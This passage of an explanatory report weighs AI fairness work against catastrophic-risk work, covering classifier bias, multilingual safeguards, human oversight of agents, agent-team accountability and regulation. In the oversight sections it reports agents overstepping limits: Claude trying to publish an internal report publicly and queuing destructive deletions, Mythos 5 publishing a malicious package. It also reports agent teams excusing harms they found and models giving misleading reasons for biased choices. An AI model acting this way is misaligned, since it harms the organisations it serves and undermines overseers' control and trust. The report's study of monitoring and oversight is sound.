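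These studies concern old systems, and neither tested a classifier for weapons or hacking. They are a good reason to test current classifiers, but they can't show that those classifiers are biased.

The matched pairs used in hiring research would work well here. A tester could write harmless biology questions in both standard English and a dialect, then compare how often each version sets off the classifier. The number of requests needed depends on the questions chosen. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between false-alarm rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the tester would need about 23,000 requests in each version. With borderline questions that set off the classifier 10 per cent of the time in one version and 20 per cent in the other, about 200 in each would be enough.

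Nationality has already affected access to Fable, through a government order rather than a classifier. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. A company with better identity checks could have complied by excluding only foreign nationals, which would have been much less fair, although it would have caused less disruption overall.

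Fairness and security both favour classifiers that don't adjust their strictness based on unverified claims of identity. A classifier should not be stricter with someone who mentions being Iranian, or more lenient with someone who claims to be a doctor, because an attacker can make the same claim. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Developers can make exceptions for professionals through schemes that verify their identity.

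### Language coverage

Safeguards that work poorly in a language may block its speakers' harmless questions because the classifier misreads an idiom, and may miss dangerous requests, which attackers can exploit. Filters on training data can have the same problem, since a list of English terms won't find a hazardous document in another language. Fairness and misuse teams therefore both want safeguards that work well across languages, even if each worries about a different error.

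Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, without the classifiers it uses in production. The model avoided giving harmful help on 94.67 per cent of harmful requests, or 99.53 per cent with the instructions from Anthropic's consumer app. These main results combine all seven languages.

An average across languages can hide poor performance in one of them. If a model handled 99.9 per cent of harmful requests safely in six languages and 70 per cent in a seventh, and the test used the same number of requests in each language, the average would still be 95.6 per cent. Nothing suggests that Fable 5.1 has a gap like this, and most of its shortfall compared with Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. But readers would need separate figures for each language to rule one out. The seven languages also exclude Bengali and Swahili, which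 many millions of people speak.

The two teams could share much of the work. Native speakers would write harmless and harmful requests from scratch, because translations miss slang and local names for things. Testers would then measure both false alarms and missed harmful requests on the same set. A developer that measured only false alarms might be pleased with a classifier that never flagged anything in Swahili because it couldn't interpret the language.

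A table of the dangerous content that filters miss in each language would show attackers where to look, so it suits tiered disclosure until the developer has fixed the filters in the weakest languages. But speakers of these languages shouldn't have to wait until then to learn which languages the developer has tested.

### Does training against bias change other safety behaviour?

Removing offensive text from training data makes a model less offensive, but several studies that Rathi and Radford cite found that it also makes the model harder to train to respond properly to offensive requests. One plausible reason is that a model needs some knowledge of abuse to recognise and refuse it. If so, a filter meant to protect minorities could leave a model less able to deal with someone who wants to harass them.

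Rathi and Radford got the opposite result in their own experiment. They trained models to refuse medical questions, and the models with filtered data learned this better than the unfiltered one. The results may differ because medicine is a body of facts, while abuse is partly a matter of tone and intent.

Bias training could also weaken safeguards simply because it is further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid a safeguard added after the main training, although it did not restore knowledge that had been filtered out of the training data. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of fair hiring decisions might also undo such a safeguard.

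Comparisons between released models suggest that a model can refuse few harmless requests without becoming more dangerous, but they can't settle the question because each release changes many things at once. In Anthropic's tests without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests and gave some harmful help in response to 5.3 per cent of harmful ones. Mythos 5 refused 0.03 per cent of harmless requests and gave some harmful help in response to 2.9 per cent of harmful ones.

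None of this is direct evidence about training a model to treat groups equally. For a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a model to reduce bias and another copy on an equal amount of neutral text, then give both the same dangerous requests and the same attempts to get around their safeguards. The neutral text would separate the effect of the fairness examples from the effect of further training. Until someone publishes such a comparison for current models, a developer that retrains a model to make it fairer should repeat its misuse tests before release.

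## Human oversight

Filters miss some dangerous requests and tests miss some dangerous abilities, so both sets of frameworks also rely on people to catch mistakes while a system is running. Responsible AI frameworks usually have a person review the software's recommendation before the final decision. This works only if the person notices bad recommendations, which is much harder when the software is an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

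### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists what the design must enable an overseer to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
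- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A recruiter overseeing the tool that sorts CVs for warehouse jobs would know, for instance, that it handles career gaps badly. They could put a rejected applicant back on the list, and switch the tool off if it began rejecting everyone over 50.

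Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no minimum share of errors they must catch. For systems that identify people remotely by their bodily features, it requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control.

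Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume without examination that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green concluded that people can't do so reliably. Newer experiments mostly support this conclusion, with one partial exception in recruitment.

### Recruiters and doctors given bad advice

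Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose both white candidates about half the time. They did so 90 per cent of the time when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and 9 per cent of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates.

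The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. But the researchers had designed the four qualified candidates to be about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment shows that biased advice can decide close calls, which are common in hiring, but it can't show whether people would reject a clearly better candidate on software's advice.

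Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some had advice from software that ignored sex and nationality, and some had advice from software that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

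The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory software as the fair software, though they followed neither closely. Those working without software tended to favour women. The fair software removed this preference, and the discriminatory software turned it into a preference for men. Participants also overrode the fair software to choose the kind of applicant they preferred, so the power to override can add bias as well as remove it.

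Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which scored the gender fairness of the candidates they considered (higher is fairer). The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the recruiters' choices from those recommendations scored 0.791. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched for candidates themselves scored 0.813, and searches made after looking at the recommendations scored highest. The difference from Wilson's study may be partly because these recruiters could look beyond the AI's list, whereas Wilson's participants had only five résumés and four minutes.

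Experts can also be misled by flawed AI advice. NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service, describes a trial in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. All could consult ChatGPT, but one group's version gave advice containing serious errors that had been inserted deliberately. The doctors given the flawed advice scored significantly lower than those given sound advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a university talk, puts the loss of accuracy at 14 percentage points.

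### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve individual commands. They approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the company tested whether people would notice an unsafe one.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

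The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check had let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping for approval. The testers were also working on a practice project, and people protecting their own systems might be more careful. These are reasons for caution, but the gap between the testers and the automated check is too large to dismiss.

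The dangerous commands in this study were obvious to anyone who read them, but an agent's mistakes may not be. It may work with software that its reviewer has never used, or exploit a flaw that nobody else knows about. Asking the agent to explain itself only partly helps, because models in the hiring tests gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that had changed with the candidate's name.

### How many actions a team can check

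Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 4,000 actions a day, or 200,000 in total. It has 12 reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviewing, and a review takes three minutes. (These figures are invented.) The share they can check is

(12 × 360 minutes) ÷ (200,000 × 3 minutes) = 4,320 ÷ 600,000 = 0.72 per cent

That is 1,440 actions a day. Checking all of them would take 1,667 reviewers.

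If the team picks its 1,440 actions at random, it has a 0.72 per cent chance of looking at any one dangerous action. Sampling works much better for repeated faults. If the agents make the same mistake 500 times a day, the chance that at least one instance is in the sample is 1 − 0.9928^500, or about 97 per cent. If reviewers recognised the mistake only 13.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would have a 39 per cent chance of catching it on the first day and a 91 per cent chance within five days.

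In *escalation*, software checks every action and sends the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose it flags 89 per cent of dangerous actions and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. The team would receive about 1,000 flags a day, which it has time to review, and the chance that a reviewer sees a given dangerous action would rise from 0.72 per cent to 89 per cent.

Reviewers can see a dangerous action and still allow it. If they blocked only 13.6 per cent of those sent to them, they would stop 12 per cent of all dangerous actions. Each reviewer would also get about 83 flags a day, and Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50 requests. The company would do better to keep flagged actions blocked unless a reviewer can give a reason to allow them, and to send reviewers fewer cases with more time for each.

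Reviewers could also check plans before the agents start work. If each agent begins ten tasks a day, the team has 500 plans to read and more than eight minutes for each. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans.

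An agent can still depart from an approved plan. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked the attempt, but a reviewer who had read only the original plan would have had no warning of it.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Companies increasingly give work to teams of agents, which adds the problem of who is responsible for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

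The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating even 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

A single agent usually made safer choices than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so a good result on one task doesn't reliably predict a good result on another.

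The researchers then tried different ways of organising the sepsis team. The last column of the table shows how much of each improvement they could explain by whether any agent had tested the finished software, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
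| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety document from the manager | 15 | 6% |
| Team with a designated safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | 32 | 62% |

The manager told one of the programmers, the safety lead, to make sure the whole system met the safety goal, and allowed it to change any file, including other agents' work. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

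Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, and when they found a harm, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or pass it on. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task, where the safety lead alone also helped less consistently. Combining the safety lead with the document worked most reliably in both tasks.

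These results support a fairly demanding version of the responsible AI principle of assigned accountability. The successful lead had a goal that covered the whole system and the power to change other agents' work, much like a risk owner who can also order repairs. A policy that makes everyone responsible for safety resembles one of the arrangements that failed.

The comparison with human accountability has limits. A company can dismiss a negligent manager and a court can question one, but neither means much for an agent, so a named person still has to be accountable for the team. The lead also ran on the same model as its colleagues. If that model were misaligned, the lead might well be misaligned too, and giving it access to every file would increase the risk. The experiment used only Claude models, all of them cooperative.

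### What a stop button has to do

The authority to stop a system applies to agents as well as hiring software, but stopping an agent takes more preparation. When a recruiter stops a CV-sorter, the applications can wait. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable, so the company must work out beforehand how to pause the job safely and restore the old version of the records.

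Human review can also be too slow. An agent that takes 4,000 actions a day acts about every 22 seconds, so it takes about eight more actions while a reviewer spends three minutes deciding whether to stop it. For irreversible actions, the company needs a control that blocks them in advance. In another case at Anthropic, Claude queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors, and the automated check stopped the commands before they ran.

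The stop control shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation, because a misaligned model might ignore an instruction to stop. Whoever uses the control should be able to cut the agent's network connection and cancel its passwords from outside. These steps can't recall what the agent has already sent out, such as the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published.

Reviewers also need their employer's support to use this authority. In follow-up interviews, professionals from the study by Gaudeul and colleagues put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. Before a catastrophe, there may be only weak evidence of danger, and a reviewer who expects blame for delaying a launch will probably hesitate to stop an agent because of it.

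### When a reviewer gives false assurance

Training also helps in both settings but offers limited protection. The KAUST abstract reports that AI training raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in an earlier trial, yet trained doctors still followed AI advice that was confidently wrong. Approving each decision carries over least well, because a recruiter can read all 40 applications but one person can't review every command from 50 agents.

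Keeping that approval step anyway can make a system less safe. Suppose a company's risk assessors expect human reviewers to stop 90 of every 100 dangerous commands, so managers give the agents wider access to the company's systems. If the reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, about 86 of every 100 will get through instead of 10, and the company would have been safer with no reviewers and tighter limits on access.

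Nominal oversight can also shift blame. Green warned that it makes front-line staff answerable for failures they had little chance of preventing, while the people who chose the algorithm escape scrutiny. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cautions that organisations should not use a human reviewer to deflect accountability. If an engineer approves a destructive command after approving 200 harmless ones, the manager who designed the job has made a more important mistake than the engineer.

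Automation bias is hard to prove in a hiring case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a court would first have to know what the unbiased decision was, and that a vendor and an employer may disagree about what is fair. Expert testimony may be the only workable proof for now. Oversight of AI agents is easier to test, because a company can plant a command that everyone agrees is dangerous and count how many reviewers block it.

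Green proposed requiring government agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An AI developer could apply the same rule by planting dangerous commands in its reviewers' ordinary work, both early and late in the day, and using the measured catch rate in its risk assessment. Anthropic still advises customers to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice makes sense if such changes are rare enough for a person to examine each one properly.

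## Competition for attention, staff and legislation

Work on fairness and work on catastrophic risk both need people who can test a model, audit a company or draft a workable law, and such people are scarce. Each side has accused the other of taking more than its share.

### Two accusations

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following month *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument, which holds that talent, money and attention are finite, so spending them on unlikely catastrophes takes them away from people AI is already harming.

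The argument holds even if catastrophes are possible. If a legislature has time for one AI bill in a session and chooses one about pathogens, rejected job applicants wait at least another year for a law on biased hiring tools. Companies may welcome the delay, because a rule about future models costs them little today, while a rule about hiring tools affects products already on sale.

Ranking risks by expected damage might also mean that a company never addresses fairness. In the invented risk matrix, an attack with a 1-in-1,000 chance had 40 times the expected damage of a hiring tool that was almost certain to discriminate. Even if the company halved the chance of the attack five times, the attack would still rank first. Critics call the result "deferred justice". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that poorer countries bear much of the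 burden when wealthy ones decide which risk matters most.

The reverse accusation is that fairness compliance uses up the effort needed to prevent catastrophes. Fairness duties come with complainants, auditors, deadlines and fines, so a manager who skips a required bias audit can expect trouble within a year or two. Cutting a week from a dangerous-capability test will probably have no consequences for the manager, because catastrophes are rare even when precautions are poor. A manager whose fixed budget can't cover both therefore pays for the audit rather than the extra week of testing.

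Compliance can also take a lot of work. Microsoft reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws and consulted over 80 employees from more than 30 teams to rewrite its internal standard, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint that engineers can find calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" too general to act on. If so, some of the effort doesn't make products fairer.

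Both accusations could be wrong. The two kinds of work might compete mainly with product development rather than with each other, or worry about one AI harm might make people more willing to act on others.

### What 10,800 people worried about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about existential risk draws public attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome,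 the likelihood of the outcome, or its impact if it happened.

Reading about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple hypotheses. In the third, impact ratings did not change significantly, and participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

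This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants gave separate ratings, so they could report more worry about everything at once, whereas a legislative committee has limited time and must choose what to discuss. Reading five headlines may also affect people differently from living through years of coverage. Most importantly, Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not budgets or laws.

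Concern doesn't always lead to action either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, recommend campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for laws that also reduce AI's larger risks.

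If they are right, attention to present harms could help prevent catastrophes. But the most effective themes were jobs and children, not discrimination, and laws on those subjects need not cover pathogens or loss of control. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general could win without anyone testing for dangerous capabilities.

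### Two research fields that rarely meet

Researchers on the two kinds of harm mostly work separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety publications and laboratories. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how much it engaged with the other field's positions and one for how much it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers scoring below 3 on both counted as disengaged.

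By that standard, 95.4 per cent of the papers were disengaged. Another 72 covered both fields' concerns with little discussion of the tensions between them, 59 tried to connect the fields critically, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do the last of these.

A paper could count as "disengaged" and still mention the other field. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40 per cent of the safety papers mentioned it, usually in passing. The figure of 95 per cent also depends on judgement. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves, and their first scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. Even so, no plausible correction would reduce the disengaged papers to a minority.

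The fields share many research problems. Both study:

- explanations of how models reach their outputs;
- tests that don't measure what they claim to measure;
- missing information about training data;
- systems that fail when conditions change;
- malicious use and weak governance.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend more joint work on how safeguards from one field affect those from the other. They cite a mathematical proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Yet none of the 59 papers that critically connected the fields dealt with robustness against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Most work connecting the fields is about values and governance, so engineers have little research to consult when a privacy measure weakens a misuse monitor.

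Roytburg and Miller found a similar split in who works with whom. In 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. Individual researchers were less divided, as about half of those with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results suggest that the two fields duplicate effort, since two groups are working on the same faulty tests without reading each other's papers. This separation doesn't show that one field is taking money from the other. They did not study funding, which could be where the two fields compete most.

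### Counting the staff

Companies publish very little about how they divide safety work. In 2023 Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'*, 2023). A year later it had 400, more than half of them full-time (The Star, *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel*, 2024). But Microsoft had also closed an ethics team. The totals don't show how many people worked on hiring bias and how many on cyberattacks.

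*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the AI safety field also grew, from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Growth in both kinds of work would be surprising if one were simply taking resources from the other, although each might have grown faster alone.

Fairness work and catastrophic risk work are both small next to the rest of the industry. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Over about a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's advertised vacancies and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI. Vacancies show which kinds of staff a company wants more of, though not how many it already has.

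How a company divides staff between fairness and catastrophic risk can matter less than how many people it assigns to the two areas combined. Suppose a hypothetical company has 5,000 employees, of whom 50 work on fairness and privacy and 100 on catastrophic risk. Moving 20 people from the first team to the second would cut the first by 40 per cent and enlarge the second by 20 per cent. Moving 1 per cent of the other 4,850 employees into these two teams would add about 48 people, enough to enlarge both by almost a third.

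Many fairness and catastrophic-risk specialists couldn't do each other's jobs. A discrimination lawyer can't design a virology test, for example. The two teams are more likely to compete for people they both need, such as the engineers who build logs, the lawyers who read new regulations and the executives who approve a release. Competition is probably worst in the last weeks before a launch, when everybody wants the same engineers.

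A company could measure this by recording how many hours those people spend on each kind of risk before and after a new duty takes effect. Microsoft, which assesses both kinds in one process, would be a good company to start with. Without such records, there is no good evidence from inside companies for either accusation.

### Grades for nine companies

If fairness and catastrophic-risk work displaced each other inside companies, firms that did well on one might do badly on the other. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, allows a rough check of this. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

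| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| Meta | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The three companies with the best grades for current harms also have the best grades for existential safety. The correlation between the two sets of grades is about 0.75 on the usual American grade-point scale (B− is 2.7, F is 0), where 1 would be a perfect match and −1 a perfect trade-off.

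The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. With only nine companies, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent range from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it relies on assumptions that letter grades don't satisfy. The whole correlation comes from the gap between three leading companies and the other six. Those six all failed existential safety, so the differences in their grades for current harms, which run from F to C−, can't show whether the two are linked. The gap could have many causes. The leaders may have more money, face more public scrutiny or publish more. All three answered the institute's survey, but only two of the other six did.

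The "current harms" grade is also a poor measure of fairness. Its nine indicators include general safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, military use and protection against fine-tuning that removes safeguards. Several of these are also relevant to catastrophic misuse, so the two grades overlap. One reviewer called the category "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

A better test would follow each company over several years to see whether one grade falls when the other rises. Even then, a company could raise both grades by hiring more people while still moving staff from one team to the other. The 2026 grades show no sign of a trade-off, but they can't rule one out.

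### How Washington separated the two aims

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI addressed both fairness and catastrophic risk. It directed agencies to act against discrimination by AI in areas such as housing, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which gave opponents of the fairness provisions and opponents of the reporting rule what they wanted.

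The federal government has since treated fairness and catastrophic risk differently. In its July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, but also called for testing frontier models for national security risks. In a separate order that month, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", and described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI's answers.

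By 2026 officials were intervening in releases. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). The White House also adopted a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it (*AISN #79*, 2026). In October a body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

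Removing fairness language therefore didn't stop federal work on catastrophic risk, but there is little reason to think it helped. The models' growing skill at hacking is a much more obvious explanation for the government's interest.

### Colorado and federal pre-emption

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, threatens both aims. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban would have covered laws on both hiring and catastrophic risk, so its opponents didn't need to agree on which mattered more. State attorneys general from both parties, child-safety campaigners, civil rights groups and AI safety groups all objected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

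In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to draft a federal law overriding them. He singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it could force models to give false answers. Colorado's legislature had already postponed that law from February to June 2026 after businesses objected. Under the order, the proposed federal law would not override state protections for children, which fits the public priorities that Trippenbach and colleagues found.

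An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and state laws on catastrophic risk continued to spread. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed laws in California, New York and Illinois that were in force or due to take effect.

The main divide in campaign funding has also been over whether to regulate AI at all. Leading the Future, a campaign group set up to discourage regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter with no new donations, according to Hashim and Irwin, while groups that favour AI safety had become major funders. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so from January 2027 a pre-emption law will need their support as well as Trump's signature.

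### Europe's two timetables

The EU put both aims into one law, but the rules for each now have different timetables. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for models with systemic risk since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, were due to apply from the same day but now start 16 months later.

Rules about possible catastrophes arrived on time and rules about everyday discrimination did not, mainly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the European Commission. European standards bodies were writing those standards while a separate group of experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, so work on the Code didn't obviously take people away from the standards. A supporter of the distraction argument could cite the difference in timing, but it isn't clear proof.

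The number of companies affected is probably more important. The Code's drafters expected only a few companies to have systemic-risk duties, while the high-risk duties cover every vendor of a listed system and many of the employers, banks and public bodies that use one. A rule that regulates thousands of organisations has many more potential opponents, whichever harm it addresses.

The delay still harms fairness. If a biased tool rejects an applicant in 2027, the applicant can use discrimination and data protection law, but the kind of logs and technical documentation that the AI Act will eventually require may not exist.

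### One law or two

Supporters of a combined law hope that people who care about either harm will vote for it, but people who dislike either half may vote against it. The record is mixed, as five measures show.

| Measure | Aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Both | Trump revoked it in 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Both | Systemic-risk duties are enforceable; high-risk duties are delayed |
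| Colorado's AI law (2024) | Fairness | The legislature postponed it before it took effect |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic risk | The governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | It took effect in January 2026 |

The two measures that combined the aims had very different outcomes, and so did the two Californian bills on catastrophic risk alone. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of combining the aims from the effects of other differences. SB 53 required much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, which may explain its success better than its subject does. An executive order is also easier to undo than the AI Act, because the next president can revoke it alone, whereas changing the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

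The AI Act's history best supports the coalition argument. The Commission's 2021 proposal mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, and much of the pressure to do so came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They could act quickly because a bill already existed. Without the work on fairness and fundamental rights, Europe might have had to start a catastrophic-risk law from scratch.

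The 2026 delay applied to the high-risk duties but not the systemic-risk ones. Legislators could separate them because the Act gives each its own chapter and start date. This separation protected the catastrophic-risk rules from opposition to the fairness rules, but it also made the fairness rules easier to postpone.

A combined law is most useful where the same provision serves both aims, such as protection for whistleblowers, secure logs or a regulator with enough technical staff. Supporters of either aim have a reason to defend that provision. Duties that serve only one aim can have their own sections, with a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one section. That clause wouldn't stop a legislature from repealing the whole law, but it would prevent a successful lawsuit over hiring rules from also ending the duty to report a dangerous model.
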